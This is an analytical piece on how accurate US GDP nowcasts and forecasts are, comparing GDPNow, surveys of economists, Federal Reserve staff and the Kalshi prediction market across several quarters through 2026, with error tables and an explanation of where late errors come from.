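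The comparison is rough because the two records cover different decades. The 1990s were calm, while GDPNow's record includes the pandemic, so predictions probably improve more between the middle of a quarter and the eve of the release than these figures suggest. The survey's errors are also measured against figures that BEA published two quarters later, but removing a revision of typical size would lower its error only from 1.9 to about 1.8, if revisions are unrelated to the forecasters' errors.

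### GDPNow's errors over time

A few very large misses account for much of GDPNow's average error. Its mean absolute error is 0.77 point and its root-mean-square error is 1.17, but if its errors followed a normal distribution, the same mean absolute error would imply a root-mean-square error of about 0.96. Higgins and McTier found an average miss of about 0.5 point in the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 points from the start of the pandemic until early 2022. Those nine pandemic quarters account for about two fifths of the total absolute error in the 56-quarter record. In the other 47 quarters, the average miss was about 0.55 point.

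Higgins plotted the average error against the number of days left until the release. GDPNow was less accurate in 2021–22 than before the pandemic or in 2023–24. In 2025 even the gold-adjusted version was unusually inaccurate from 31 January to 27 February, before the trade reports showed how much firms had imported ahead of the tariffs.

The errors shrink unevenly as the release approaches. The estimate of net exports improves most when an advance trade report comes out, and the estimate of inventories improves near the end of each month, when the last inventory data arrive. A forecast made the day before one of these reports can be much less reliable than one made the day after.

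The table shows how GDPNow's estimates changed in three recent quarters, in percent at an annual rate.

| Quarter | GDPNow's first estimate | Estimate at the quarter's end | Last estimate | BEA's first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| First, 2026 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Third, 2026 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Over these three quarters, the average miss was 1.6 points for the first nowcast, 0.3 at the quarter's end and 0.6 on the eve of the release. Three quarters are far too few to show that the data released in October make forecasts worse, and averages over many quarters show that they make forecasts better. But in a single quarter, a backcast can easily be less accurate than the nowcast it replaced.

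GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 became less accurate as more data came in. On 23 March it was 2.0 percent, the rate BEA announced five weeks later. On 1 April, retail sales and a manufacturing survey lowered expected consumption growth from 1.9 to 1.5 percent. The next day, the trade report lowered the expected contribution of net exports from −0.23 to −0.76 percentage point, and on 7 April other reports lowered expected investment growth. By then the estimate was 1.3 percent. The final estimate was 1.2 percent, 0.8 percentage point too low (Atlanta Fed).

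A steady estimate is not necessarily accurate. GDPNow's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 nearly halved after early August and ended 0.1 point from BEA's figure. A year earlier, it barely moved during the government shutdown and ended 0.8 point too low. For the fourth quarter of 2026, the estimate has ranged from 2.9 to 3.7 percent over eight updates and was 3.1 percent on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026). That narrow range is weak evidence of how close the estimate will be to BEA's figure.

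Early in a quarter, a survey of economists can be as accurate as a model. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) predicted GDP growth of 2.5 percent for the third quarter, 0.9 point below BEA's first estimate. The previous survey, three months earlier, had predicted 2.2 percent. GDPNow's prediction was too high by 2.8 points on 3 August and by 0.6 point on 18 August.

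### Forecasts of quarters that have not begun

D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. Their benchmark was a rule that always predicts the past average growth rate. The forecasters made their predictions around the middle of the current quarter. The table shows the results converted to root-mean-square errors, in percentage points at an annual rate.

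| Quarter predicted | Constant growth, 1974–1991 | Survey, 1974–1991 | Fed staff, 1974–1991 | Constant growth, 1992–2001 | Survey, 1992–2001 | Fed staff, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Next | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Two ahead | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Four ahead | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Errors were smaller in the 1990s because the economy was steadier, not because forecasters had improved. In the earlier period, the survey's and the staff's errors for the current quarter were both more than a third smaller than those of the constant-growth rule. In the later period they were less than a tenth smaller, and for quarters further ahead neither the survey nor the staff did better than the rule. Four quarters ahead, the staff's forecasts were worse than the rule's by a statistically significant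 margin.

Forecasters had less information because growth in one quarter had become a poorer guide to growth in the next. D'Agostino and Whelan regressed growth on its value a quarter earlier and got a coefficient of 0.27 for the first period and 0.12 for the second. The square of the coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in growth that past growth explains, which is about 7 percent for the first period and 1.4 percent for the second. In the 1990s, even perfect knowledge of the current quarter's growth would have reduced the error of such a forecast for the next quarter by less than 1 percent.

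The results agree with Bańbura and colleagues, who concluded from a wider set of studies that forecasts are clearly more accurate than assuming constant growth only for the current quarter and the one just past. The gain for the current quarter in the 1990s was small partly because most of the monthly reports on a quarter are still unpublished in the middle of it.

Faust and Wright ran 145 real-time tests on data from 1980 to 2000, which show how much of the staff's advantage came from estimating the current quarter more accurately. The table gives root-mean-square errors for output growth forecasts from the staff, a regression on the past four quarters of growth, and a weighted average of many small regressions, each with one extra indicator. In the last two columns, the method starts from the staff's estimate of the current quarter.

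| Quarter predicted | Fed staff | Regression on past growth | Same regression, with staff's current quarter | Average of many regressions, with staff's current quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.17 | 2.77 | | |
| Next | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.66 | 2.48 |
| Two ahead | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.76 | 2.53 |
| Three ahead | 2.76 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.69 |
| Four ahead | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.66 | 2.58 |
| Five ahead | 2.41 | 2.66 | 2.64 | 2.61 |

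For the current quarter, the staff's error was 22 percent smaller than the simple regression's, and the staff came closer in 63 percent of cases. Even this gap was not statistically significant at the usual levels, although the staff did beat several of the factor models by a significant margin. For the next quarter, the regression was as accurate as the staff on its own and slightly more accurate when it included the staff's estimate of the current quarter. The staff's error rose by more than half a point from the current quarter to the next and then stayed roughly level, with forecasts for five quarters ahead no less accurate than those for the next quarter.

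The dozens of extra indicators improved the forecasts little. The average of many regressions usually beat the simple regression slightly, but most of that advantage disappeared in the calmer years from 1984. In those years the staff's error for the current quarter was 1.75 points, against 1.91 for the regression. For the next quarter, the staff's error was 2.12 points, against 1.78 for the regression when it started from the staff's estimate. Faust and Wright also found that, beyond the current quarter, a roughly equal mix of the staff's forecast and the average of many regressions did modestly better than either alone.

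It is also hard to show that central-bank staff predict GDP better than private forecasters. Using data up to 1991, Christina and David Romer reported in 2000 that the staff had been better at predicting both inflation and output. Hubert (2014), in *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance*, reviewed later studies and repeated the comparison with growth forecasts from 1981 to 2001. The staff were better at predicting inflation, but neither group had an advantage on GDP.

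The staff may still have known something useful about the current quarter. When D'Agostino and Whelan regressed actual growth in 1992–2001 on both forecasts, the staff's had a weight of 0.86 and the survey's −0.33, which was not significantly different from zero. The staff's forecasts therefore seem to have tracked the ups and downs in growth better, even though their errors were as large as the survey's. Their errors were probably this large partly because the forecasts were too low on average, as Faust and Wright also found.

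### Models, surveys and markets near the release

The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists has been about as accurate as GDPNow. Higgins and McTier found that both missed by about 0.5 percentage point on average before the pandemic. From 2020 to early 2022, the survey missed by 1.7 points and GDPNow by 1.9. The Journal now collects forecasts in the week after the first employment report of the quarter, two or three weeks before BEA's release, so its economists match the model without the final trade and inventory reports. The Atlanta Fed concludes that GDPNow's record is not compelling evidence that the model beats professional forecasters, although it appears to do well against other conventional statistical models.

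Higgins also compared GDPNow's forecasts 20 days before the release with those from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly survey of about 50 forecasters. He calculated the average errors of both, and of GDPNow's final estimates, for GDP growth, consumption, net exports, inventories, and government spending and fixed investment combined. The mean of these 15 average errors rose from 0.39 percentage point in 2014–2019 to 0.65 in 2021–2025. Neither period includes 2020, so the first pandemic year cannot explain the increase.

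The table compares predictions made shortly before BEA's first estimate for four recent quarters.

| Quarter | BEA's first estimate | GDPNow | Wall Street Journal survey | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | −0.3 | −2.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 1.4 | 3.0 | over 2 | 2.8 |
| First, 2026 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 or more | over 2.2 |
| Third, 2026 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | about 3.2 |

The figures for the survey and Kalshi in early 2025 come from *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (2026), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Kalshi was closest that quarter, when GDPNow's standard version still counted gold imports. The survey was closest in each of the next two quarters in the table, according to *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?* (2026), on the same blog. GDPNow was closest in the third quarter of 2026. It was also closer than the market consensus for the third quarter of 2025. BEA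 announced growth of 4.3 percent, while the consensus had been 3.2 percent, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2025), and GDPNow's estimate was 3.5 percent.

Horpedahl's post about the third quarter of 2026 compares five predictors over the 14 quarters from the start of 2023, measuring their errors against BEA's latest figures. Kalshi had a slightly lower average error than the Journal's survey and was the closest in six quarters. The St. Louis Fed's model was closest in five, but it had the highest average error of the five predictors because its other misses were so large. GDPNow and the New York Fed's model were closest in two quarters between them.

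Horpedahl regards the New York Fed's model as generally poor. It is at a disadvantage partly because its last weekly estimate before the GDP release on 29 October 2026 came out on 23 October, without the reports on September's durable goods, goods trade and inventories. Factor models like this one also don't add up GDP from its components, which matters most when nearly all the monthly data are available.

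Averaging Kalshi and the survey gave an error of 0.68 point, lower than that of any single predictor. This overstates the gain a forecaster could have expected, because Horpedahl picked the best of ten possible pairs after seeing the results. With only 14 quarters of data, the small gap between Kalshi and the survey could easily be luck. Scoring against revised figures also makes the predictors look more alike. BEA's first estimates have recently been about 0.8 point from its latest figures, which is about as close as the best pair of predictions came.

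Kalshi's record is not independent of the others, because traders can see GDPNow, the survey and the banks' forecasts before they bet. The market's accuracy therefore depends partly on how well traders weigh those forecasts. Their judgement helped in early 2025, when they did not take GDPNow's −2.7 percent at face value.

Combining predictions helps only with errors that the forecasters do not share. If each forecaster's error has a shared part with variance C and an individual part with variance D, the average of n forecasters has an error variance of

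C + D / n

If the shared and independent parts of forecasters' errors have equal variance, averaging two forecasters lowers the typical error by 13 percent, and averaging any number of them lowers it by at most 29 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, most of the error was shared. All four sources followed by the blog Economist Writing Every Day predicted growth well over 2 percent, and some predicted over 3. The blog's *GDP Forecasts for the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) attributes the error to a fall in government spending that the models missed.

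The Federal Reserve staff's recent nowcasts are still secret, so outsiders cannot yet compare them with these predictors. The minutes of the Fed's meetings give a general idea of them. According to the June 2025 minutes, the staff thought that GDP was growing again, that private domestic purchases were still expanding and that imports had fallen sharply in April. Higgins noted that this mostly matched BEA's later figures. The staff had also seen exports strengthen in April, but exports fell at an annual rate of 1.8 percent over the quarter.

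### Why the last estimate still misses

Some data are still missing the day before the release, so a forecaster has to guess their values, how BEA will fill the same gaps, and whether it will make special adjustments. How much a wrong guess matters depends on how much the GDP component involved usually varies. The table, from Higgins's slides, gives the standard deviation of each component's contribution to growth in percentage points. A forecaster who always predicted a component's average contribution would typically miss by about that much, so a good forecast should miss by less.

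| Component | Share of GDP (percent) | 2000–2019 | Late 2020 to mid-2025 | How closely monthly data follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 68.2 | 1.18 | 2.08 | Closely |
| Business fixed investment | 13.8 | 1.00 | 0.56 | Closely for structures, poorly for intellectual property |
| Housing | 3.9 | 0.57 | 0.52 | Closely |
| Inventories | −0.2 | 1.33 | 1.87 | Moderately |
| Net exports | −3.0 | 0.86 | 1.81 | Moderately |
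| Government | 17.2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | Moderately, less so for federal spending |

Inventories and trade cause larger errors than the components with the weakest monthly data, because they vary so much. Employment figures are a poor guide to investment in software and research, but the contribution of all intellectual property to GDP growth has a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage point, so even a useless forecast of it would usually add little error.

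The components' swings have also come to offset each other. If the six contributions varied independently, the standard deviation of GDP growth would be the square root of the sum of their squares:

2000–2019: √(1.18² + 1.00² + 0.57² + 1.33² + 0.86² + 0.52²) = 2.3

Late 2020 to mid-2025: √(2.08² + 0.56² + 0.52² + 1.87² + 1.81² + 0.54²) = 3.5

The actual figures were 2.3 and 2.1. Before the pandemic, the components behaved on balance as if they were independent. Since then, much of the movement in one component has offset movement in another, as when firms import goods and put them in warehouses. If a model captures only one of two offsetting movements, as GDPNow did in the first quarter of 2025, its error can be larger than the movement in GDP itself.

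Higgins and McTier found that consumer services, at 45 percent of GDP, were consistently among the smaller sources of GDPNow's error before the pandemic, probably because spending on rent, utilities and health care is usually steady, but were among the largest between 2020 and early 2022. Errors in government spending did not shrink as each pandemic quarter went on, and just before the release they were nearly as large as those in services. Forecasts made about 75 days before the release became less accurate by similar amounts in GDPNow and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, except for state and local government spending, where a distorted equation in GDPNow made its accuracy fall much more. The rest of GDPNow's decline in accuracy probably occurred because the economy had become harder to predict.

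Some late errors come from how BEA treats the data. The adjustment for imported medicines in early 2025 and the government shutdown at the end of that year each moved growth by more than GDPNow's average miss.

GDPNow was fairly accurate for the second and fourth quarters of 2021, but mainly because errors in its components happened to cancel out. For the first quarter of 2022, GDPNow predicted growth of 0.4 percent and economists in the surveys expected about 1 percent, but BEA announced −1.4 percent. Most of GDPNow's error was in net exports, though its estimate of purchases by households and firms was only 0.3 point below BEA's 3.7 percent.
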